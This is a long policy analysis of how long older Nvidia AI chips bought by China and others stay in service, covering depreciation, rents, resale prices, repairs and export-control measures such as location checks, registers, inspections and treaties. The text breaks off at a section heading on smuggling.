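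Princeton CITP expected this pressure to be much stronger. It cites an index on which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as older ones, and concludes that H100s would become uneconomical at any rent in data centers short of power. A B200's peak 8-bit arithmetic per watt is only about 1.8 times that of an H100. The gap can be wider when the chips are running models, but IFP found that Nvidia's similar claim of a 30-fold advantage compares Blackwell at its best with Hopper at its worst. IFP estimated that the H200 roughly matches Blackwell's performance per dollar on many inference tasks, but that Blackwell does up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best.

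### Owners who cannot buy newer chips

A Chinese company that can't buy B200s gains by keeping an A100 until the income from the chip no longer covers its running costs. The shortage of better chips raises that income.

Huawei's chips are the main lawful alternative. By IFP's figures, the H200 has 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the 910C has about 2.4 times as much as an A100. A Chinese data center with no spare electricity could therefore gain processing power by replacing A100s with 910Cs. But Huawei's chips are scarce and its software is unreliable, so most Chinese owners that get 910Cs probably run them alongside their Nvidia chips.

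### The dispute over useful life

The best-known argument over how long AI chips last is about accounting. Companies depreciate equipment, which means they spread its price over the years they expect to use it. An H100 that costs $40,000 with its share of the server reduces reported profit by $6,667 a year if depreciated over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. The longer period makes current profits look better without changing how much cash the company has.

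Amazon extended the depreciation period for its servers from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. Amazon went back to five years for part of its equipment in January 2025, according to Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026).

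Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called such extensions "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" in November 2025. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In October 2025, the blog post *Depreciation* (2025) had compared AI chips with bitcoin-mining machines, which owners depreciated over five years despite an estimated economic life of 16 months. The comparison is imperfect because an AI chip that is too slow for training can still answer users' requests, whereas a mining machine can do only one calculation and quickly becomes unprofitable when more efficient machines appear.

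Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argued that AI chips have an economic life of about three years. He calculated that an H100 earned a $36,000 profit in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the useful life of the company's chips and servers at five to six years.

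Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. Brightman considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was a good investment, but it doesn't determine when the owner should switch it off. An H100 that shows a $4,400 loss after $6,667 of depreciation still brings in more cash than it costs to run.

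The sides also disagree about income. Zeoli calculated the cash earned by a $40,000 H100 bought in late 2023, rented 70 percent of the time and costing $0.40 an hour to run:

| Year | Cash earned after running costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 |
| 2 | $17,800 |
| 3 | $14,700 |
| 4 to 6 | about $12,000 a year |

The figures for the last three years assume that the rent stays at $2.35 an hour. On that assumption, the chip earns about $101,000 over six years and still makes a profit after depreciation in its fourth year. Zeoli finds some fault with the accounts, which spread depreciation equally over the years even though rents fall as a chip ages. Depreciation therefore takes 21 percent of the cash the chip earns in the first year and 56 percent in the sixth. A fast-growing company owns mostly young chips, so its profits look better than they will when growth slows.

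Burry's critics also pointed to old chips that were still in heavy use. Colette Kress of Nvidia said that A100s shipped six years earlier were running at full utilization, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited by Ma, said that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. It added that inference often doesn't need the newest hardware and that China's demand for chips was "insatiable". SiliconANGLE expected a typical chip to spend two years training models, two answering users in real time and two on less urgent work, but thought the big cloud companies would settle on depreciating chips over five years.

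Nvidia has an obvious interest in Kress's claim, and full utilization doesn't mean high rental prices. But contracts give the claim some support. Zeoli reports that CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Burry could still be right that some companies overstate their profits, since a chip can earn too little to justify its price and still be well worth running. The size of the installed base depends on whether chips are worth running, not on whether they justify their price.

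### When older generations left service

Cloud companies' retirement dates show how long owners with access to newer chips have kept old ones.

| Nvidia chip | Launched | Retired by | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Microsoft Azure, 2023 | 9 years |
| P40 and P100 | 2016 | Microsoft Azure, 2023 | 7 years |
| V100 | 2017 | Microsoft Azure, September 2025 | 8 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud, September 2026 | 10 years |

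The Azure dates come from Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* and the Google date from Zeoli, who counts nine years of service for the P100 and about seven for the K80. Zeoli may have counted from a date after launch. According to Zeoli, none of these chips was retired for having stopped working. If cloud companies keep the A100 for seven to ten years, they will retire it between 2027 and 2030, and the H100 two years later.

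Frontier training has a shorter cycle. IFP found that developers used recent generations to train their most advanced models for about four years on average. In December 2025, more than three years after the H100's launch, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mostly of Hopper chips. IFP expected later generations to spend less time at the frontier because Nvidia now releases a new one roughly every year. The four-year average describes developers that could buy the next generation, so it is weak evidence of when a Chinese developer will stop training on H800s.

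Software can also end a chip's useful life. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, and version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped the V100's generation after eight years. The oldest generation it supports is Turing, from 2018, and it also supports the A100 and A800, the Hopper chips (including the H800 and H20) and Blackwell. If Nvidia also supports these later chips for eight years, support would end in 2028 for the A100 and A800 and in 2030 for the Hopper chips, but Nvidia could choose other dates.

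A chip keeps working after Nvidia stops supporting it, and its owner can keep using the last compatible version of CUDA and the programs written for it. Running new models and tools on the chip gets harder over time, as they come to depend on newer versions of CUDA. A large company can adapt them itself, as DeepSeek's engineers did when they wrote their own communication software, but a hospital or university with one server may give up sooner.

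### The second-hand market

Most old chips change users without changing owners. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that operators rarely move or dismantle an installed rack, so when a contract ends they rent the same machines to someone else. Loan agreements also bar CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, from selling their chip servers in the ordinary course of business.

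Laurent describes a smaller trade in the hardware itself. Cloud companies and AI laboratories supply used chips as they upgrade. Specialist resellers test and refurbish data center equipment, and individuals sell single cards on internet forums. Most buyers are businesses, researchers and hobbyists who want computing power for less than the price of new chips. Resellers offer warranties of 30 days to three years, but the warranties Laurent quotes don't transfer to the next buyer.

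The prices below are asking prices, mostly from the third quarter of 2026, so buyers may pay less. The Chinese price for the V100 is from March 2026, and the other Chinese prices are from mid-2025. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* describes the Chinese A100 and H100 prices as black-market prices. The H20 price is BNN Bloomberg's estimate for new chips.

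| Chip | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 gigabytes | $530–$1,200 | $800–$1,000, in bulk |
| A100, 40 gigabytes | $2,000–$4,500 from individuals, about $7,800 refurbished | – |
| A100, 80 gigabytes | $7,000–$9,500 | $20,000–$30,000 (memory size not given) |
| H100 | $16,000–$27,000 | $45,000–$53,000 |
| H20 | – | more than $17,000, as part of an eight-chip server |

A100s and H100s cost two to three times as much in China as they did elsewhere a year later. The different dates may explain part of the gap, but the export controls probably explain most of it, because V100s, which are too slow to be covered by the export thresholds, cost about the same in China as elsewhere. Sellers in China can charge more for the controlled chips because of scarcity and legal risk.

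At the surplus calculated earlier, $0.83 an hour or about $7,300 a year, a used 80-gigabyte A100 bought outside China would earn back its price in 12 to 16 months. A buyer who paid $20,000 to $30,000 in China would need about three to four years at the same surplus. Chinese buyers must therefore have expected to earn more per hour or to use the chips for several more years.

Prices elsewhere are low partly because used chips are hard to install. The A100 modules made for Nvidia's shared boards don't fit ordinary servers, and a forum user quoted by Laurent wrote that they can be found for as little as $2,500 because most people can't use them. Princeton CITP makes the same point about whole data centers, where a buyer needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies that have all four are often the ones trying to sell.

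### Princeton's argument and the rents of 2026

Princeton CITP argued in December 2025 that demand for older chips was too weak to justify depreciating them over five or six years. It said that Nvidia's data center sales, at more than $115 billion a year, far exceeded what buyers of used chips could absorb, and that each new generation would reduce what anyone would pay for the last. It compared this drop in resale value with the effect of Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. It also cited rents of $2.10 an hour for the H100, down from a peak of more than $8, and $1.35 for the A100.

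Over the next year, H100 rents rose instead, reaching about $3.11 in November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report. That is 48 percent higher than Princeton's figure, and both figures come from Silicon Data. The price of one-year H100 contracts had already risen from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price. In late 2025, CoreWeave's H100 customers had been renewing at 5 percent below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*.

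The A100's rental price also recovered, though the evidence is less consistent. Ornn found that it rose 20 percent between March and September 2026, while occupancy rose from 74 to 90 percent and the capacity on offer grew by 13 percent. CoreWeave reported that prices for its A100 and Hopper generations rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. But the $1.38 list price from October is barely above Princeton's figure for the previous December.

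Older chips held their value partly because a faster chip isn't always cheaper to use. Ornn calculated that generating a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, cost $0.12 on fully used A100s and $0.27 on H100s. For an older model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters, the costs were nearly equal, at $0.28 and $0.26. The exact ratios are uncertain because the gpt-oss-120b tests used different software and settings on the two chips, and the A100's figure for the larger model is an estimate.

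Several measures give reason for caution about the recovery in rental prices. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, found that every chip model in Ornn's data rented in October for at least 9 percent more than it would have under a steady six-year decline, but A100s and H100s had spent more time below that predicted price than above it. Prices also differ depending on whether analysts measure transactions or advertisements. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53.

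Rising rents may also be a sign of financial trouble. The financial website ZeroHedge, cited by 星島日報, suggested that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, forcing some companies to rent instead of buy. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Other data from the same weeks showed no general fall in rents. EconoTimes reported that H100 and H200 rents rose in the week to 28 November while the B300's fell. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported that B200 rents had risen much faster than H100 and A100 rents since May.

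Princeton CITP was wrong about 2026, when demand grew fast enough to absorb both old and new chips. Its account of how a glut would work is still plausible, and one year of shortage doesn't rule out a glut. But its claim that rents had already fallen to running costs plus a small margin doesn't fit Zeoli's cost estimate. At $1.35 an hour, a fully rented A100 earned more than three times the $0.40 it cost to run. Rents could fall far enough to ruin some investors before owners had a reason to switch the chips off.

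### Repairs in China

Chinese owners can also have old chips repaired. By July 2025, around a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to two of them in Shenzhen that spoke to Reuters. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before moving into AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. The other had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, and could repair up to 200 a month.

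The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the other charged about 10 percent of the chip's original price. The firms test software, diagnose faulty circuit boards and memory, repair fans and replace broken parts. At Chinese prices, repairing an A100 costs 5 to 14 percent as much as buying another. Owners in most other countries have less need for such firms, because Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China.

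The two repair firms that spoke to Reuters could repair at most 8,400 chips a year. If the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought before October 2023 fail at 5 percent a year, about 17,500 of the roughly 350,000 still working will fail in the next year. The two firms could repair nearly half that number, but they mostly repair H100s, which Chinese companies could not lawfully import at the time. If all dozen repair firms matched the smaller of the two, they could repair 28,800 chips a year, but that estimate may be too high because the two could be among the largest.

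No published figures show how many repairs succeed or how long repaired chips last. Even modest success would keep more chips in use. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and repairers fix half of those, the annual loss falls to 2.5 percent. After five years, 88 percent of the chips would still work, compared with 77 percent without repairs.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean far more faults than operators' replacement records show. Repairers see only the chips that break, and many of the faults they fix may be minor. Nvidia argues that using restricted chips without its support makes no technical or economic sense. The growth of repair firms suggests that many Chinese owners disagree, although large training clusters may still suffer without Nvidia's support.

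### Resale within a country and across borders

When one Chinese company sells 1,000 A100s to another, China still has the same number of chips. But the sale can require a US licence, and it can change what the chips are useful for. A developer that buys servers from several owners and links them can train larger models than the previous owners could. If a company breaks up a cluster of 2,000 H800s and sells the servers to 250 businesses, the chips can still run models for users but can no longer work together to train one.

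A used chip sold abroad leaves one country's installed base and enters another's, where it counts as an arrival just like a new chip. The potential supply is large compared with China's lawful purchases. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Reselling 1 percent of them to China would add about 40,000 H100 equivalents, or 9 percent of the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China bought lawfully. Lawful sales to China would still need a licence.

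High rents currently limit how many used chips reach the market, because owners outside China earn more by keeping them than by selling them. More would be sold if rents fell sharply, or once cloud companies began to retire H100s in large numbers. Chinese buyers would have a strong incentive to buy them, having paid two to three times as much as buyers elsewhere.

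## What rules and technical measures can do about chips already sold

US export law normally doesn't restrict an owner that simply keeps using an old chip. A government that wants to monitor or limit such a chip can instead modify the chip itself, usually by changing its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It can also work through the owner, who may want repairs or newer chips, or through the country where the chip is.

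| Measure | Needed from the chip | Needed from the owner | Needed from the host government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A secret key and suitable firmware | Installing the software and connecting the chip to a network | Little |
| Operating licence on the chip | Security hardware that can block the chip | Accepting firmware that could later disable it | Tolerance of foreign control |
| Withholding support or sales | Nothing | A need for service or more chips | Nothing |
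| Register | A serial number | An accurate declaration | A law requiring declarations, if the owner wants nothing from the United States |
| Inspection | A serial number | Access to the site | Consent |
| Buy-back or trade-in | Nothing | Willingness to sell | Permission to take the chips away |
| Treaty | A serial number | Moving chips to a monitored site | Agreement and enforcement |

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

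In delay-based location verification, a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken shows how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

*maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds*

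*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example with a server in Osaka. A signal from a chip in a Tokyo data center takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and can't be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. That range includes Shanghai but also all of Japan.

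A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but a slow one proves very little because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a signal took about as long to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back as from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Regulators would need servers close to the chips they want to check. Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Johor would have to reply to a server in Singapore within a round trip of about 20 milliseconds to show that it wasn't in Hainan or mainland China. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

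The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about the price of 46 eight-chip H100 servers.

IAPS concedes that a skilled and determined adversary could probably defeat the check. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses the most sophisticated messages. A register of where each chip should be would make false reports harder to sustain.

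Location checks have a more basic limitation for the chips China bought before the controls. An A100 sold lawfully to a company in Shanghai in 2021 is supposed to be in China, so confirming that it is there would add little. A lasting change in its reply time might mean that someone had moved it, but a change in the network could have the same effect. If one company sold the chip to another in the same building, the reply time wouldn't change.

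Location checks are more useful for old chips in other countries. They could show whether H100s installed in Malaysia are still there, or help deter owners from reselling them to Chinese buyers.

### Which chip generations support it

IAPS thinks Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably perform this function after a firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The H800, H20 and H200 are also Hopper chips, so a similar update may work on them.

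In December 2025, Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. The software can estimate a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the location feature was to come first to the newer Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features for attestation, the process of verifying a chip's identity and condition.

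| Generation | Examples | Support for location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100, A800 | Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was examining options |
| Hopper | H100, H800, H20, H200 | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia was examining options |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | First generation to get Nvidia's location feature |

Fleet Intelligence runs on some older chips. Converge Digest quotes Lambda, an American cloud company, as saying it uses the software on both Blackwell and Hopper chips. But daily.dev, a news site for programmers, says in a summary of Nvidia's launch post that the cryptographic identity check works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. On a Hopper chip, the software can therefore report temperature and faults but doesn't offer the same proof of which chip the data comes from.

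Nvidia offers the software for free, and customers install it themselves. A cloud company might install it to find failing chips early, but an owner that has moved chips unlawfully would have no reason to.

Hardware fingerprinting may also eventually help with older chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of a stored key, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. If it works on A100s and in large data centers, it might be possible to identify a chip without modern attestation.

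### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help verify that the chip had not been illegally diverted.

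The duty therefore depends on a transaction. An A100 that stays with its owner in Malaysia would be unaffected, but selling it to another Malaysian company would bring it under the Act. An older chip might still be able to comply, because the mechanism need not be electronic, and the bill's options include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also listed certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips.

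The Act would add little in China. A resale there already needs a US licence, and a seller that ignores that requirement would probably ignore the new one too.

The committee's text also sets a slow timetable for stronger measures. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, some requirements might not arrive until about the end of 2030. Rehman criticises these delays and the word "periodic", which doesn't guarantee surprise inspections.

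The bill's supporters want Congress to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks' office, reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate version would include it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed including a group of chip bills in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the measure by then, and its scope could still change. An amendment Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June begins with a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them.

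The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Its software for Blackwell is better evidence that location checks are feasible on new chips, but it doesn't show whether they are feasible on A100s.

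The industry's more serious objection is that foreign customers may see a tracked American chip as a security risk and buy from Huawei instead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that a timing check doesn't reveal a chip's exact location, expose the data it processes, or require a remote off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that reliable checks would let the government approve more exports. Neither reply gives existing owners much reason to cooperate, since they already have their chips.

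### Licences built into the chip

A location check only provides information. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a way to act on it. A security module on each chip would check for an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the key expired, the module would stop the chip from working. The module would also check that the chip's firmware was approved and up to date, so an owner couldn't keep using a version with a known security flaw.

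The report proposed phasing in the system. Manufacturers could first use a firmware update to add a basic licence to chips awaiting export to high-risk places. They would then make chips that show permanent signs of tampering, and later chips that fully resist it. CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. The system would also require records of who owns each chip and sometimes physical inspections.

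Only the first stage could apply to old chips, and CNAS was thinking of planned exports. A manufacturer can load the firmware before it ships a new chip. A company in Hangzhou that has run its H800s since 2023 would have to install the update itself. It would gain nothing from doing so, and someone in the United States might one day switch the chips off. Unless Nvidia already has a way to force an update, which it denies, the retrofit depends on the owner's consent.

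*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it. Its more secure design puts thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, and each one checks for permission to operate. Manufacturers could build these blocks only into future generations of chips, not add them to chips already sold.

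Many customers would object to any chip that a foreign government could disable. A hospital could lose the use of its computers because of a diplomatic dispute, a hacker or an administrative mistake. Nvidia says its chips have no "kill switch", as Fudzilla reports, and has argued that adding one would be a bad idea. CNAS replies that licences don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that some commercial hardware already uses such licences. This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of a shutdown, because the licences are meant to make it possible to stop a chip.

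### Withholding support, parts and new chips

The United States can refuse to help owners without touching their chips or asking the host country. Nvidia already can't repair or replace restricted chips in China. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can fix problems in large clusters of smuggled Nvidia chips, and the same uncertainty applies to lawfully bought ones. The repair firms in Shenzhen can mend individual chips, but keeping thousands of them working together is harder.

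Even a completely effective ban on repairs would work slowly, because only a small share of chips fail each year. Withholding software would also have a delayed effect, because owners can keep using the versions they have.

The strongest argument against withholding support is that it wastes a chance to bargain. An owner that can't get service from Nvidia has no reason to accept Nvidia's firmware or tell the company where its chips are. The US government could instead permit repairs for owners that agree to location checks or inspections. But this would prolong the life of chips the government no longer allows Nvidia to sell to China. Better information may justify that for a small owner that can't train a large model, but the case is much weaker for a cluster of several thousand H800s.

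New sales give the Bureau of Industry and Security more leverage. It could require a Chinese company that applies for H200s to declare its A100s, A800s and H800s as well. But Beijing has kept most H200s out of the mainland, so an American licence is worth less to the applicant. Chinese officials could also forbid companies to answer. Refusing licences is a stronger threat in Southeast Asia, where data center operators want to expand. The 90-day provision in the November 2026 rule already relies on this threat.

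### Registers and declarations

A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. US law doesn't generally require owners to keep such an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald point to one exception, the Data Center Validated End User program, which requires approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported, but wouldn't require it to.

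A register of future exports would not include an A100 that shipped in 2021. Nvidia's records could identify the chip's first buyer, but that buyer was often a server manufacturer or distributor, which may have sold the chip to one of many small resellers. Officials could probably find the current owner only if that owner came forward.

The usual objection to registers is that honest owners would declare their chips and others might not. Supporters reply that officials could compare declarations with sales figures and investigate the difference. For old chips, that comparison is imprecise because the failure rate is uncertain. Depending on that rate, between 82,000 and 108,000 of the H800s China bought should still work. If owners declared 82,000, the other 26,000 could be broken or hidden. That is enough H800s for 12 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

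Owners could close much of this gap by reporting the serial number of each dead chip and keeping the chip for inspection. But if a register begins years after the sale, inspectors can't examine the chips that owners have already thrown away.

### Inspecting large sites

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. The data center first sends its inventory and a map of its racks. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and confirm that the equipment works. The sample can be small if the missing share is large:

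*chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing) ^ chips checked*

If 10 percent of the declared chips are missing, inspectors who check 22 have a 90 percent chance of discovering that some are. If only 1 percent are missing, they need to check about 230 for the same chance.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already remove failed chips, so the disruption would be small. They propose starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The method needs a register of serial numbers so that officials can specify which chips to deliver.

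Inspectors can confirm a declaration more easily than they can find an undeclared site. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checked declared nuclear facilities in Iraq but missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Chip inspectors could similarly compare site visits with trade records, electricity use and company accounts. Inspectors can also be deceived at a declared site. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors in this way to conceal chip smuggling.

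Large installations are easier to notice because they need substantial power and cooling, and many people know about them. But even an important cluster can be hard to spot. At 700 watts each, 2,048 H800s draw about 1.4 megawatts, and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s drew just over 3 megawatts. Either cluster would fit inside a larger commercial data center, where outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from other servers. A single server in a university would be even harder to find, though it could do far less.

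Staffing is another constraint. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't give the agency enough resources. They propose that the bureau accredit private auditors, which it doesn't yet do. Malaysia's government could make inspections a condition of operating a data center. In China, American inspectors would need Beijing's consent, and the original buyers of A100s and H800s never agreed to inspections.

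### Buying chips back

A government could also pay owners to give up their chips, but this would be expensive at the prices Chinese buyers paid in 2025. If chips have failed at 5 percent a year, China still has about 253,000 working A100s and A800s from its lawful purchases. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, they would cost $5.1 billion to $7.6 billion. The 96,000 H800s still working would add $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion at H100 prices. In total, the government would spend roughly $9 billion to $13 billion to remove the computing power of 176,000 H100s, and such a large purchase would probably push prices up.

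If the US government bought the chips back, owners would offer their least useful ones first and could spend the money on Huawei chips. Beijing could also prohibit the sales. For the A800, American taxpayers would be paying Chinese companies about twice what Nvidia had charged them a few years earlier.

A trade-in scheme makes more sense outside China, where used chips are cheaper and owners can buy new ones. Nvidia could offer a discount on Blackwell chips to customers that return their Hopper chips for destruction or monitored reuse. Taking back 40,000 H100s, or 1 percent of the Hopper chips shipped outside China by October 2025, would cost about $640 million to $1.1 billion at $16,000 to $27,000 each. That would stop those chips from reaching Chinese buyers through the second-hand market. But destroying working chips wastes computing power while customers are short of it, so monitored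 reuse would often be better.

### Treaties that cover existing chips

A treaty could give inspectors the legal access that export law can't. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would gather existing chips into monitored facilities. It covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is about 51 A100s or 107 H20s by peak arithmetic speed, so it would cover all the large Chinese clusters discussed so far. Taikang's 16 H20s, equal to 2.4 H100s, would be exempt.

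Monitoring the sites that hold AI chips needs no new features in the chips. Owners would move their chips to declared sites, or their governments would bring existing sites under monitoring, and inspectors could then count the chips and check their use. An A100 bought in 2021 would be treated the same as a smuggled H100 or a new Huawei chip, so no one would need to establish how each one arrived.

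The main objection is political, because the United States and China would both have to accept limits on a technology they consider vital, and each would fear that the other had kept chips back. Sales records for old chips are too uncertain to rule that out. Advocates can reply that neither side needs to find every chip if it would probably detect a hidden stock large enough to matter. Detection is plausible for 100,000 hidden H100s but much less so for 2,000. A stock that small could still matter, since 2,000 H800s were enough to train DeepSeek-V3.

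Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a different kind of agreement to monitor how chips are used. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the copies with the developer's account of the training run. A central register, which IAPS also recommends, would help stop anyone from building up a large untracked supply. Shavit expected older chips without these features to become less of a problem as they aged and faster ones replaced them.

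The failure rates measured so far don't support waiting for the old chips to break. Shavit's assumption is more plausible if obsolescence means that newer chips make the old ones too small a share of the total to matter. The assumption also requires monitoring to begin with the new chips, because each year that manufacturers ship chips without it, they add to the stock that has to age out.

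## How long the old stock stays significant

A stock of chips can be significant because it is a large share of all computing power, or because it is enough to do something important, such as training a capable model, regardless of what others own. The chips that China bought lawfully are quickly becoming a negligible share of the world total. They are still a sizeable share of the computing power inside China, and better software lets them do more each year.

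### Shares of the computing power in China

Chips bought lawfully from foreign companies provided a little under a quarter of the AI computing power physically in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk supplies the figures for lawful and Chinese-made chips, and Epoch AI supplies the figure for smuggled ones.

| Source | H100e | 90 percent interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 23% |
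| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 45% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 33% |
| Total | about 2 million | | |

Because of uncertainty about smuggling alone, the lawful share could be between 16 and 28 percent. Including the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower it to 15 percent.

Huawei accounts for 78 percent of the Chinese-made computing power, and nine smaller companies for the rest. ChinaTalk is unsure whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. If they fall short, the old Nvidia chips provide a larger share of China's useful computing power than the table suggests.

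A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, somewhat below the total in the table, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations. An official total might also omit smuggled chips.

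Chinese production is now reducing the old stock's share of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Those chips and the licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in the autumn would bring the total in China to about 3 million H100e by the end of the year. The 460,000 H100e that China bought through 2025 would then make up about 15 percent. The true share is probably lower, because this calculation leaves out newly smuggled chips and the 2026 output of Huawei's Chinese competitors.

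Huawei may not sustain this pace. About 430,000 of its 2026 chips depend on high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese companies have reportedly ordered 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards. If each card counts for at most 0.30 H100e, the ceiling for a chip below the main export threshold, the order could add as much as 900,000 H100e.

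### How many chips smugglers have brought in

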